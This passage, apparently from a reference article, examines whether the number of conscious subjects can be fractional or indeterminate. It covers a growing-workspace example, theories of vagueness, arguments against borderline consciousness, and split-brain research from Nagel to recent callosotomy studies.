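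The argument from gradual change suggests that consciousness doesn't begin at an exact size. If so, a count of 0 or 1 won't fit every intermediate size. For a workspace of size 1,250, for example, Schwitzgebel and Nelson's options include a real number, the open interval (0,1) and the set {0,1}.

Measuring the workspace more carefully wouldn't tell us which to choose. Schwitzgebel's 2023 paper uses nearly the same example to illustrate indeterminacy instead of definite fractions. In that version, a workspace of size X is determinately conscious, one of size X − 1,000 is determinately not, and sizes X − 360 and X − 742 are unclear cases (1,640 and 1,258 if X is 2,000). Since the same physical series can illustrate either view, the choice depends on what kind of fact, if any, there is about the sizes in the middle.

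### Amount, or closeness to a border

A decimal such as 0.25 could represent an amount. The workspace of size 1,250 would then definitely be a quarter of a subject, and the answers "zero" and "one" would both be wrong.

A decimal could also show how close an indeterminate case is to a determinate one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson give the example of a case that is indeterminate between zero subjects and one but much closer to being determinately one, which we might label 0.9. The label gives the case's position within the indeterminate range, much as we might say that a man with thinning hair is most of the way to being clearly bald. It doesn't mean that nine-tenths of a subject exists. In such a case, neither "zero" nor "one" is determinately right or determinately wrong.

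The two readings of 0.25 give different totals for four separate machines, each with a workspace of size 1,250. If each machine contains a quarter of a subject, and such amounts add up, then the four together contain one subject. If 0.25 instead measures how close each machine is to being a subject, the total is not one on any standard. The machines are exactly alike, so either all four meet a given standard or none do, and it is indeterminate whether the total is zero or four.

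Closeness also requires a scale, which some kinds of indeterminacy lack. Schwitzgebel discusses David Papineau's view that "conscious" may fail to pick out one property over another. A silicon duplicate of a person would be conscious if the word refers to a functional state, but not if it refers to a state of living neurons. Papineau compares this to an old word for whale oil after traders introduce a petroleum product that looks and works the same. There may be no answer as to whether the word covers the new product, and it makes no sense to ask how close the product is to being whale oil. The set {0,1} could represent the silicon duplicate, but there would be nothing for a decimal to represent. Schwitzgebel defends only the indeterminacy of cases between clear ones, and doubts that "conscious" is indeterminate in Papineau's way.

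### Three curves from zero to one

Even if 0.25 does state an amount, the example's two endpoints don't fix the values between them. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that the number of subjects might vary with workspace size linearly, logarithmically, sigmoidally (along an S-shaped curve) or in some other way. They give no formulas, so the three curves here are this reference's illustrations. Let *s* be the size of the workspace.

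- On a linear curve, the value is (*s* − 1,000) / 1,000, and every added unit contributes equally.
- On a logarithmic curve, the value is log<sub>2</sub>(*s* / 1,000), and early additions contribute more than later ones.
- On a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, growth is slow at first, fast around the middle and slow again near the end. With its centre at 1,500 and a scale of 100, the formula is L(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s* − 1,500)/100</sup>).

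The logistic formula L gives about 0.0067 at size 1,000 and 0.9933 at size 2,000, but in the example these values should be exactly 0 and 1. Subtracting L(1,000) from L and dividing the result by L(2,000) − L(1,000) corrects both values. At size 1,250, L is about 0.0759, so the adjusted value is (0.0759 − 0.0067) / (0.9933 − 0.0067), or about 0.07.

| Workspace size | Linear | Logarithmic | Logistic, rescaled |
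|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,250 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 1,500 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1,750 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At size 1,250, the logarithmic value is more than four times the logistic one, though both curves fit everything the example stipulates. To reach a quarter of a subject, the workspace would need a size of about 1,189 on the logarithmic curve, 1,250 on the linear one and 1,392 on the logistic one. Choosing between them would require a theory of how much each addition to the workspace contributes, and global workspace theory doesn't supply one. The order of the cases is the same on all three curves, since a larger workspace always gets a higher value. Someone could therefore be confident that a system of size 1,500 is nearer to a whole subject than one of size 1,250 without trusting any particular value.

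### A sharp line at the bottom of the scale

Reading the decimal as an amount brings back a sharp line between no consciousness and some. On all three curves, the amount is zero at size 1,000 and above zero at size 1,001. So there is a definite answer at every size to whether the system has any consciousness, even though the change at the line is tiny (0.001 of a subject on the linear curve).

Schwitzgebel criticises a similar position, which he calls the Luminous Penny View. On this view, consciousness is like money. A sea anemone might have $1.50 of it and a human being millions, but having one cent is still sharply different from having nothing. He objects that it is hard to find any creature with only a cent. A lizard has complex eyesight, so if it is visually conscious at all, its experience presumably has more detail than a single gray dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails.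 Anyone looking for a minimal experience must either look among systems so simple that the view is close to panpsychism, or suppose that some animal with rich senses experiences only a dot.

The objection assumes that a small amount of consciousness is a simple experience. On Bostrom's view, a computer with 0.01 of a mind would have a fully detailed experience in a very small quantity. A lizard could likewise experience its whole visual scene, but in a small quantity. This avoids the problem of the gray dot, but it is harder to justify for a growing workspace than for an unreliable computer. Bostrom's computer goes through the same states as a perfect one, whereas a larger workspace shares more information among more processes, so one would expect growth to make the experience richer rather than supply more of the same experience. The workspace therefore gives weaker support for fractional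 subjects than Bostrom's computer does, unless someone can explain why growth should increase the number of subjects and not just the detail of what one subject experiences.

### How (0,1) differs from {0,1}

Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe the open interval (0,1) and the set {0,1} together, as records that commit us to less than a decimal does. The two look almost the same, but no number belongs to both. The interval contains numbers such as 0.07, 0.25 and 0.999 but not 0 or 1, which are the only members of the set. So if we write (0,1) rather than {0,1} for the workspace of size 1,250, we mean that the answer is a fraction and not a whole number.

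The interval suits someone who accepts fractional subjects but doesn't know which curve is right. If they knew that one of the three curves above was right, they could narrow the range to between 0.07 and 0.32. The interval also suits someone who thinks that no single fraction is correct, because the theory of consciousness leaves several curves equally good. Both hold that there is definitely more than no subject and less than a whole one. Someone who finds fractional subjects absurd should write {0,1} instead of using (0,1) as a cautious way of saying that the matter is unclear.

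### A whole number, but no particular one

The set raises its own puzzle, because if the count can only be zero or one, it may seem that one of those answers must be right.

The puzzle is a version of the much older sorites paradox, which Mahtani (2018) explains in *Vagueness* with a heap of a million grains. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, we can argue, one grain at a time, to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The same argument applies to the workspace. A workspace of size 2,000 is a subject, and removing one unit never seems to turn a subject into a non-subject, so after a thousand removals a workspace of size 1,000 should still be a subject, although we stipulated that it isn't. Mahtani lists supervaluationism, the degree theory of truth and the epistemic theory among the most popular responses to such paradoxes, and each gives a different account of what {0,1} means.

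Supervaluationists hold that our use of a vague word leaves some cases open, and that we could settle them in various ways without misusing the word. Each acceptable way of settling them all is a "sharpening". For the workspace, a sharpening of "conscious subject" puts a line somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 and counts every system at or above the line as a subject. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. Two sample lines, at 1,200 and 1,600, are enough to illustrate this.

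| Statement about the workspace of size 1,250 | Line at 1,200 | Line at 1,600 | Over all sharpenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are zero subjects | False | True | Indeterminate |
| There is exactly one subject | True | False | Indeterminate |
| There is a whole number of subjects | True | True | Determinately true |
| There is 0.25 of a subject | False | False | Determinately false |

It is true that there is a whole number of subjects wherever we put the line, even though neither "zero" nor "one" is determinately true. On a supervaluationist reading, then, a defender of indeterminate counts can't use the workspace to reject the whole-number assumption that Schwitzgebel attacked in 2024. They can use it only to reject the stronger claim that the number is always a *determinate* whole number, which is how he and Nelson put it in the title of their later paper.

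Supervaluationism implies that it is determinately true that there is a size at which one more unit takes the number of subjects from zero to one. Every sharpening has such a size, but no particular size is determinately the one. Critics find this hard to accept because it sounds like the sharp change that gradualists deny. Supervaluationists answer that nature contains no such jump, and that the claim that such a size exists is true only because every way of making our language precise would draw a line somewhere.

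Sharpenings can also give an exact meaning to the decimal that measures closeness. If every line between 1,000 and 2,000 is equally acceptable, a quarter of them fall below 1,250, so 0.25 is the share of sharpenings on which that system is a subject. Giving more weight to lines near 1,500 can produce the logistic value of 0.07 instead. Supervaluationism doesn't determine how much weight each line deserves, so the choice of curve remains open.

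The example is also tidier than a real case would be, because it stipulates a sharp line between size 1,000, at which the system is clearly not a subject, and size 1,001, the first unclear size. In a developing animal, it would probably be unclear where the unclear cases begin, so it would sometimes be unclear whether to write 0 or {0,1}.

### Degrees of truth, and a line nobody can find

On a degree theory, statements can be partly true. Smith, who defends such a theory, describes some sentences as truer than the false ones but not as true as the true ones. Suppose that at size 1,250, "There is one subject" is true to degree 0.25 and "There are zero subjects" is true to degree 0.75. These decimals measure how true the statements are, so they don't imply that the system contains a quarter of a subject.

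In the most familiar version, called fuzzy logic, an "or" statement is as true as its truer part, and an "and" statement is as true as its less true part. "There are zero subjects or there is one" then has degree 0.75. At size 1,500 on the linear curve, its degree falls to 0.5, so the claim that there is a whole number of subjects is half true, whereas supervaluationists count it as wholly true. The contradiction "There is a subject and there isn't" is also half true at that size, which many philosophers regard as a serious defect. Smith offers fuzzy plurivaluationism as a solution to the problems of earlier degree theories. It allows many assignments of degrees to be equally acceptable, so someone who adopted it could accept all three curves.

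Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. The boundary for "conscious subject" might lie at a workspace size of exactly 1,437. A workspace of size 1,250 would then contain zero subjects, though nobody could find that out. The correct record would be a single whole number. An epistemicist could still write {0,1}, but only as a list of the answers we can't rule out. A decimal would be an expected count, such as 0.25 for someone 25 per cent confident that the system is a subject.

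In a footnote, Schwitzgebel considers a version of the idea that this theory lets consciousness have a sharp boundary without anything dramatic happening there. In this version, many slightly different properties each have their own cutoff on the scale of workspace size, and only one of them is consciousness. If something important changes at the cutoff for consciousness, we should expect evidence of a sudden change, and he argues that the evidence doesn't fit this. If nothing important changes there, we have little reason to care about that property more than about its neighbours, and "conscious" behaves just as an epistemicist would expect any vague word to behave.

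### Arguments against borderline consciousness

All of these readings of {0,1} except the epistemicist's require that it can be indeterminate whether a system is conscious. Schwitzgebel knows of only two sustained arguments against this possibility, by Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon.

Antony argued in 2008 that anyone who fully grasps a vague concept must be able to conceive of its borderline cases. For "bald", we can picture a row of men with gradually less hair, because the amount of hair varies smoothly and obviously bears on baldness. Antony finds no comparable feature for "conscious state". Felt qualities and a point of view don't qualify, since anything with either is already conscious. Physical and functional features don't qualify either, because our concept of consciousness is neutral between materialism, dualism and idealism. Workspace size is one of these features. Someone who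 rejects global workspace theory still has the concept of consciousness, so we can't learn from the concept alone that workspace size bears on whether a system is conscious.

Schwitzgebel answers that we may not fully grasp the concept of consciousness. In 1500, people might have thought that metals shaded gradually from lead into gold and that a sharp line divided living from nonliving things. Both views would have been close to the reverse of the truth, yet "gold" and "alive" still referred to real things in nature. Antony allows that our concept of consciousness could become graded as we learn more, so Schwitzgebel thinks the two of them needn't fundamentally disagree.

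Antony's earlier paper, *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then familiar versions of the identity theory, functionalism and dualism are false, because they tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties. Conversely, someone who finds one of those theories well supported has a reason to think that the concept is either not sharp or not correct.

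Simon's 2017 argument starts from the premise that every borderline case of a vague term must have a description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. A height of five foot ten might do this for "tall". He argues that no physical or structural description can do this for consciousness, because we can conceive of zombies, which are physically identical to human beings but have no experience. If every physical description is compatible with there being no experience, then knowing that a workspace has size 1,250 can't by itself show a competent speaker that it is a borderline case. Simon also considers descriptions of experience, such as slowly falling asleep or listening to ever fainter sounds until one can't tell whether one hears anything, and replies that each is compatible with a definite cutoff that the person fails to notice.

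Schwitzgebel objects that Simon, like Antony, concludes too quickly that there are no borderline cases because we can't describe any. This seems right, since Simon's test concerns what a speaker could work out from mastery of a word, and nature may contain unclear cases that we can't recognise with our present words.

Schwitzgebel considers a further objection, for which he thanks Ryan McElhaney. One clearly bald man can be nearer the border than another because he has more hair, but it isn't obvious that one clearly conscious state can be nearer than another to being nonconscious. Schwitzgebel replies that the clear cases of some vague terms may all be equally clear. Cars, bicycles and buses are equally clear examples of vehicles, while a motor home with its wheels off and a piece of cardboard used as a sled are not clear examples. Alternatively, states that are less vivid, or that fewer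 processes can access, may lie nearer the border. He prefers not to rest his case on this second suggestion, but a scale of workspace sizes needs it.

Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that orthodox property dualists should become panpsychists if they accept the linguistic theory of vagueness. Orthodox property dualists hold that consciousness is a nonphysical property that arises in some physical things by laws of nature. The linguistic theory says that vagueness comes from our words and not from the world. Goff argues that anyone who accepts both must say that it is never vague whether a thing is conscious. If some large objects are conscious and others aren't, the laws must then be so exact that a slight adjustment to one fundamental particle could remove all consciousness from an object, which he finds deeply implausible.

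Goff's argument depends on how well we know what consciousness is. In *What Is Acquaintance with Consciousness?*, Simon takes its premise to be that our most general concept of consciousness acquaints us with the property itself. According to Schwitzgebel, the argument implies that we should be able to discover by reflection alone every way of making the word "conscious" more precise. He doubts that even an excellent grasp of consciousness would let us do this. We might know that the essence of gold is to have 79 protons and still not know how to classify an atom whose protons were held unusually far apart. A materialist who accepts global workspace theory can avoid the argument, since it is aimed at dualists.

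Michael Tye accepts both sides of the conflict. Schwitzgebel's review of Tye's 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a "paradox of vague consciousness". If consciousness depends on something that comes in degrees, like workspace activity, any exact cutoff would be arbitrary, yet borderline cases seem impossible to conceive. In Schwitzgebel's account, Tye responds by positing a sharp property, consciousness*, that all matter has. An animal is conscious when matter with this property is arranged in the right way, and it can be unclear whether it is. Tye would therefore still need the set {0,1} for some animals. Schwitzgebel objects that this adds a new fundamental property to nature to satisfy a conceivability test that we should reject.

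### Do these arguments exclude a quarter of a subject?

Schwitzgebel and Nelson leave this open, but the arguments of Antony, Goff and Simon, taken at face value, settle it. All three conclude that it is never indeterminate whether a thing is conscious. Someone who assigns exactly 0.25 of a subject to the workspace of size 1,250 can agree, because on that view the system definitely has some consciousness and systems of size 1,000 or smaller definitely have none.

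Simon's argument is hard to adapt. It may be reasonable to expect competent speakers to recognise why a case is borderline, but nobody expects them to know the value of every quantity their words describe. People used "hot" and "cold" competently for thousands of years without being able to say what made one bath 311 kelvin and another 312. Antony's argument is easier to adapt, because he could ask what there is a quarter *of* and find no theoretically neutral answer. Schwitzgebel could then reply, as he does about borderline cases, that our concept may be incomplete.

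Definite fractions also make the result that Goff finds implausible less extreme. If the amount of consciousness rises smoothly from zero, adjusting one particle can change it only slightly. The laws must still be exact, but no such adjustment adds or removes a whole subject.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson mention one argument that clearly counts against indeterminacy but not against fractions. If nothing at the fundamental level of reality is vague, and phenomenal unity (the relation that holds experiences together) is fundamental, then unity can't be vague. Unity could still have a definite half-strength, because that isn't vague. They add that Dennett would have denied that unity is fundamental. A similar argument applies to consciousness itself. It gives people who think consciousness is fundamental a reason to prefer a decimal or a sharp line to the set {0,1}, but it gives no such reason to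 those who think consciousness results from complex structure, as workspace theorists do.

### Trying to imagine it

Much of this resistance comes from a simpler thought, that borderline consciousness seems inconceivable. Schwitzgebel's blog post *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) calls this the main objection. We can imagine that there is something it is like to be a garden snail, or that there is nothing it is like, but we can't imagine anything in between.

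Schwitzgebel and Nelson use the example of Marcel, who is drinking tea, eating cake and remembering Combray. If we take away the warmth and the taste, he is still one subject with fewer experiences, rather than a third of a subject. We can then remove details from his memory of the night-light in his bedroom, first the chains and then the glass, until only a dim glow remains. He is still having an experience. Once the glow goes too, there is no subject. However small the steps, we seem to imagine either one subject or none at each stage.

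Schwitzgebel replies in another post, *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), that the objector is asking for something nobody could do. Imagining a state from the inside means imagining what it is like, but there is nothing that a borderline state is determinately like. Anyone who imagined a definite feeling would therefore have imagined the wrong state. Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a crowd through a filter that lets through only people who are determinately bald. No borderline cases of baldness will appear, because the filter removes them.

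The reply removes a reason to doubt that borderline consciousness exists, but any reason to believe in it has to come from the graded basis of consciousness. Schwitzgebel also allows that if we had independent grounds for thinking that every conscious state must be imaginable from the inside, our inability to imagine borderline states that way would count against them. Antony considered a similar reply in 2008 and answered by repeating that imagining the boundary means imagining what borderline states are like. Schwitzgebel observes that this restates the demand without defending it.

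A faint or confused experience is easy to mistake for a borderline one. A reader of the 2021 post offered as a borderline case the patchy, incoherent experience of having retinal surgery under local anaesthetic and hearing the surgeon and the anaesthetist talk without taking in what they were saying. Schwitzgebel answered that if there was determinately some experience, however little, the patient was determinately conscious. At most, there might have been moments when it was unclear whether there was any experience.

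His 2023 paper suggests better candidates, though he doesn't commit to any of them, including animals of intermediate sophistication, fetuses at some stage of development, and people passing into or out of dreamless sleep or anaesthesia. In these cases the whole organism would be borderline conscious, so {0,1} could be the right count. He also discusses images flashed on a screen. People usually see an image shown for 200 milliseconds before another covers it, and usually don't see one shown for 30. At some duration in between, it may be indeterminate whether they consciously see it. But a person watching the screen is having many other experiences, so the number of subjects is still one.

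Schwitzgebel and Nelson use the same reply to defend definite fractions, but it fits them less well. If the workspace of size 1,250 contains exactly a quarter of a subject, nothing about it is indeterminate, so asking what it is like needn't be contradictory. On Bostrom's account of amounts, the question has an easy answer, because a quarter of an experience feels exactly like the whole. But we can't imagine, from the inside, its being only a quarter. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's other reply, that imagination is a poor test of what is possible, works better here. We can't imagine what echolocation is like for a bat, but nobody concludes that bats don't experience it.

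## Split-brain patients: one mind, two, or no whole number

The growing workspace is an imaginary case between no subject and one, but surgery for severe epilepsy has produced real cases that may lie between one and two. To stop seizures from spreading, a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the brain's hemispheres. Researchers still disagree about whether the patient then has one mind or two.

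People disagreed about whether cutting the callosum would divide the mind before any surgeon had tried it. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter (2018) reports that Gustav Fechner predicted in 1860 that the cut would turn one self into two, much as cutting a worm makes two worms. The psychologist William McDougall expected his own consciousness to stay whole and offered to let the physiologist Charles Sherrington cut his callosum if he ever became incurably ill. A surgeon named van Wagenen performed the first operations around 1940, and the neurologist Andrew Akelaitis found very little wrong with the patients afterwards. Schechter thinks van Wagenen probably left some of the callosum uncut. Akelaitis also lacked the right tests, which researchers developed for a new group of patients in the 1960s.

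### Asking one hemisphere what the other saw

The right hemisphere receives what a person sees to the left of the point they are looking at, and the left hemisphere receives what they see to the right of it. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere produces speech. An experimenter can therefore show something to one hemisphere and ask the other about it.

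Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, describes a typical experiment. The word "key-ring" appears on a screen so that "key" reaches only the right hemisphere and "ring" only the left. The patient says she saw "ring", yet her left hand may pick out a picture of a key and pass over pictures of a ring and a key-ring. Similarly, patients typically can't name an object they are holding in the left hand.

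*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from both sides of the debate, describes how Donald and Valerie MacKay flashed a digit to the right hemisphere of a patient known as Joe and taught him a guessing game. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he said the right number. This looks like two agents talking to each other, but a single agent who knew the number and had trouble saying it might also have found the game helpful.

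Bayne sets out two arguments that split-brain patients have divided experience. If the patient's experiences of "key" and "ring" were unified, she should experience both words together, and nothing she says or does suggests that she does. Different information also guides her two hands and her speech, and the simplest explanation is that the experiences behind them are separate. Bayne thinks both arguments have force but notes that divided behaviour doesn't guarantee divided experience. Three-year-olds who have been sorting cards by colour often keep doing so when told to sort by animal, even though they can say what the new rule is, and nobody concludes from this that they have two streams of consciousness.

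### Nagel's five options

Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, considered five descriptions of these patients:

1. They have one mind, in the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere is an unconscious automaton.
2. They have one mind, in the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere has some conscious states that belong to no mind.
3. They have two minds, one of which can talk.
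4. They have one mind, with oddly disconnected contents that come from both hemispheres.
5. They have one mind most of the time and two during the experiments.

He rejected the views that the right hemisphere is an automaton or has only stray conscious states, because its behaviour is too intelligent and well organised. Later evidence supports him. Bayne cites an experiment in which Roger Sperry and colleagues found that the right hemisphere recognised pictures, and responded to them emotionally, about as well as the left. The right hemisphere's lack of speech is no reason to deny that it is conscious, because infants and people who have lost their language to brain damage are conscious.

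Nagel found it impossible to understand from the inside how a single mind could have disconnected contents. We expect a person who sees two words at once to be able to compare them, and these patients can't. Two minds fit the experiments better, but outside the laboratory the patients behave like anyone else. In passages quoted in an essay on the iCog site, Nagel compares this smooth cooperation to two people using a two-handed saw or playing a duet. He worries that if it can hide two minds, we might all have two. Further cuts could separate vision from speech within one hemisphere, so the same reasoning might lead to more than two minds.

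Nagel also found it implausible that a second mind appears only for the experiments. Flashing words on a screen doesn't change the patient's anatomy, and the only reason to suppose that a mind comes and goes is that it would explain the results.

Nagel concluded that "no whole number of individual minds" fits these patients, but he gives no fraction, and none of his arguments would help anyone calculate one. The abstract of *Split Brains* interprets him as holding that the question has no answer because there is no countable number of minds. This is more accurate than reading him as arguing for a fraction, which is an easy mistake to make. Mind Matters' *How Can We Know If Patients With Split Brains Have a Single Mind?* (2025) quotes a review that cites him in connection with the idea of "one and a half first-person perspectives".

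The set {1,2} doesn't quite express Nagel's view either, because it implies that one and two are both acceptable answers and that nothing settles which is correct. Nagel thought both answers fail, because the ordinary idea of a single subject doesn't fit these patients. A faithful record of his conclusion would leave the count blank and describe how the hemispheres do and don't work together.

The iCog essay accepts the consequence Nagel wanted to avoid. It argues that each hemisphere is conscious and that the whole brain is conscious too, because of the hemispheres' experiences and the relations between them. A split brain is clearly one thing made of two large parts, so we don't worry about whether it is one brain or two, and we could treat minds the same way. This view needs no fractions, but anyone giving a count would have to say whether they were counting parts or wholes.

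### Two minds in one person

Schechter argues that split-brain patients have two minds, and tries to explain why they still seem like single people. As the National Humanities Center summarises her book, each split-brain human being contains two minds, two subjects of experience and two agents, but is still "one of us". Her explanation depends on self-consciousness. Neither hemisphere recognises the other as someone else or can tell itself apart from it, and both think of the whole human being as "I".

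If she is right, the patient is two subjects and one person. These are whole-number answers to different questions. Averaging them would give 1.5, which would not be the number of anything in the patient.

Some structures below the cortex still connect the hemispheres after the operation, and Schechter devotes a chapter to the objection that they leave the two minds with too much in common. She discusses the outer parts of the visual field, associations between meanings, emotion, attention and the control of movement. Her wider case for two minds relies on the difference between direct and indirect interaction. Within one mind, thoughts affect one another directly, whereas two people influence each other through what they say and do. Much of the communication between separated hemispheres is indirect, as in Joe's guessing game. The connections below the cortex are harder for her to explain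 because they are direct.

Schechter therefore takes up "non-discrete minds", which are not completely separate from each other. A defender of two minds can point out that sharing a part doesn't usually reduce a count. For example, conjoined twins who share a liver are still two people. This is a good answer if the hemispheres share only a little, such as a general mood. It becomes weaker as they share more, and any exact point at which two minds become one would be arbitrary. So even someone who counts two minds in these patients may need the set {1,2} for patients whose hemispheres share much more.

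History also suggests a difficulty with fractional minds. In 1844 the physician Arthur Wigan argued that everyone has two minds, partly because some people had lost almost a whole hemisphere and carried on reasonably well. Schechter, retelling his argument, remarks that nobody could do this after losing half a mind, "whatever that would even mean". We can say what it means to lose half a brain, or the ability to speak. To say the same of half a mind, we would need a quantity that falls by half while something of the mind remains. Neither surgery nor illness provides an obvious candidate.

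### One stream that changes sides

Bayne argues that split-brain patients may have a single, fully unified consciousness at every moment. He objects to the view that they have two separate streams of consciousness because the hemispheres share too much information. For example, a patient known as N.G. could match patterns she felt with her left hand to patterns on the right of her view, though she couldn't match those she felt with her right hand to patterns on the left. Some patients whose corpus callosum is only partly cut can combine what they feel with their two hands but not what they see on the two sides.

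Defenders of two streams often explain everyday behaviour by duplication. When a patient moves her eyes freely, both hemispheres see the whole scene, so each stream has its own copy of the experience. Bayne replies that we normally identify an experience by its content, time and subject, so one subject can't have two identical experiences at once. This objection doesn't apply if subjects are bundles of unified experiences, because the copies would then belong to different subjects. Bayne has some sympathy with this way of counting, but he assumes for the sake of argument that the patient is one subject. His other reply applies on either definition of a subject. Two streams with the same view of a room might still include different aims and feelings, so duplicating the visual experience wouldn't guarantee coordinated behaviour.

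The patient may instead have one partly unified consciousness, in which two experiences are each unified with a third but not with each other. Bayne grants that this fits the experiments better than two entirely separate streams. He still doubts that it is coherent, because he finds it hard to conceive that there is something it is like to be partly unified. We can't imagine a bat's experience either, but we can easily conceive that a bat has some.

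He prefers the switch model, which the neuropsychologist Jerre Levy proposed after a series of experiments. Levy and her colleagues made composite pictures by joining halves of two different faces or objects down the middle, so that each hemisphere saw a different half. On the vast majority of trials, patients gave a single response, and nothing in their words or expressions suggested that the other hemisphere disagreed. Changing the task could change which half they reported. Teng and Sperry found that six patients could report letters or digits shown on either side alone, but missed many when they appeared on both sides at once.

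Levy came to think that consciousness moves between the hemispheres as attention shifts. In the key-ring experiment, the patient would be conscious of "key" at one moment and "ring" at another, but never of both at once. She would seem to have two simultaneous experiences only because the switches are so quick.

If so, patients should notice sudden changes in what they experience, but they rarely mention any. Bayne suggests that the damage may also prevent them from noticing. He compares them to patients with brain damage who, when asked to imagine standing in a square in Milan, left out the buildings on their left. When they then imagined facing the other way, they named the missing buildings and left out the ones they had just described, and the inconsistency didn't trouble them. The comparison makes it less surprising that split-brain patients rarely report changes, but it isn't evidence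 of switching.

Evidence about attention is mixed. Holtzman and Gazzaniga found that giving one hemisphere a demanding task could interfere with the other's performance, which suggests that the two share a supply of attention. But Luck and colleagues, whom Bayne also cites, found that the hemispheres search a visual display with independent systems of attention. Independent searches are easier to explain if both hemispheres are conscious at the same time.

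### When the number changes over time

On the switch model, the location of consciousness changes, but there is always one subject. Nagel's fifth option allows the number to change, and Charles Marks and Michael Tye have defended versions of it in which a patient has one stream of consciousness in daily life and two under experimental conditions.

Neither view requires a fraction. Let *n*(*t*) be the number of subjects at time *t*. On the switch model, *n*(*t*) is always 1. On the view of Marks and Tye, it is 2 during experiments and 1 the rest of the time. A patient who spends one hour of the day in experiments would have an average of (23 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 24, or about 1.04 subjects, over the day, but would not have 1.04 subjects at any moment. If the change from one to two is gradual, the count may be indeterminate for a short time. It could be written as {1,2} for those moments and as a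 single number for the rest of the day.

Bayne presses Nagel's objection to the claim that the number changes, which is that the patient's neural structure seems to stay much the same when she enters the laboratory. A defender could reply that the experiment's demands change how the hemispheres work together, even if the fibres stay the same. Bayne can't rule this out, but he points out that hard mental work doesn't split anyone else's consciousness.

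### What still crosses after the operation

By 2020 it was clear that a good deal of information passes between separated hemispheres. De Haan and colleagues report that every patient tested could indicate the presence and location of a flash anywhere in view, with either hand or in words. Patients can also judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two dots shown in quick succession appear to move. Only a few can compare shapes or objects across the middle of the visual field. Emotional arousal also seems to cross. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, attributes this to inputs from below the cortex that both hemispheres share.

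From extensive tests of two patients, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) drew the stronger conclusion in *Split brain* that perception had divided but consciousness had not. As expected, neither patient could compare objects across the middle of the visual field. But both could respond to things on either side with either hand or in words, contrary to the textbook account. One patient was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left and at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right, whichever way he responded.

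Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres could be cueing each other without any single conscious control. For instance, one hemisphere might use a tiny movement of the eyes or face to detect where the other had seen something. Both patients also had their surgery decades before the tests, and Pinto himself suggested, according to Discover magazine, that patients might develop new ways to reconnect information over time.

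The two sides disagree partly about what would count as a single mind. Pinto's results concern which responses a patient can make, while the number of subjects depends on which experiences are unified. De Haan and colleagues accept that two agents could coordinate their responses, and that one agent could have poorly integrated experiences, like someone watching a film with the sound out of sync. They agree that the evidence doesn't yet show whether there is one consciousness or two, and that the answer may be something in between.

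More recent work supports the older view of division, at least in some patients. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller reported that some German patients had completed a version of Pinto's task while cameras tracked their eyes. He found no sign of a unified control system. De Haan presented the earlier results again there and added that the type of response made no difference even when patients were confident in their answers. Both may be right about their own patients. The Italian patients whom Pinto tested had lived with a divided callosum for decades, and the German patients for only a few years, so the hemispheres could be working together differently in the two groups.

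### A patient with one centimetre left

The surgeon who operated on BT, one of the German patients, left about a centimetre uncut at the back of the callosum. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared him with three patients whose callosum had been cut completely. Because the fibres at the back mainly serve vision, they expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but to fail at tasks involving touch and language. He passed the touch and language tasks as well.

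| Patient | Callosum | Fingers counted on the right / left of view | Touch located on the same / opposite hand | Objects named in the right / left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 4 of 4 / 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 / 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 / 4 of 5 |
| NR | Fully cut | 4 of 5 / 2 of 5 | 7 of 8 / 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 / 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 3 of 3 / 0 of 3 | 26 of 26 / 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 / 0 of 1 |
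| LJ | Fully cut | No result | 3 of 4 / 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 / 1 of 5 |

TJ attempted only one object with her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing there. Yet when someone touched that hand, she could point to the correct spot with her left thumb every time. Bekir and colleagues infer that her right hemisphere felt the touch and her speaking left hemisphere had no access to it.

Brain scans fit the same pattern. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients whose corpus callosum was partly cut, including one with only a centimetre left. Only a complete cut caused widespread disruption. Coordinated activity is an imperfect sign of communication, though, because two disconnected hemispheres may respond alike to the same sights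 and sounds. Researchers on the project have since scanned eight patients watching a film to study this effect, according to an abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society.

These results are strong evidence against calculating the number of subjects from the share of fibres cut. The simplest such rule adds that share to one, so an uncut brain has one subject and a fully cut brain has two. If BT's surgeon cut 85 per cent of the fibres (an illustrative figure), BT would have 1.85 subjects. He should then behave much more like TJ than like a person with an intact brain, but he does the opposite. Bekir and colleagues conclude that disruption doesn't grow in proportion to the cut, and they suggest a threshold below which the remaining fibres can't keep the hemispheres working together.

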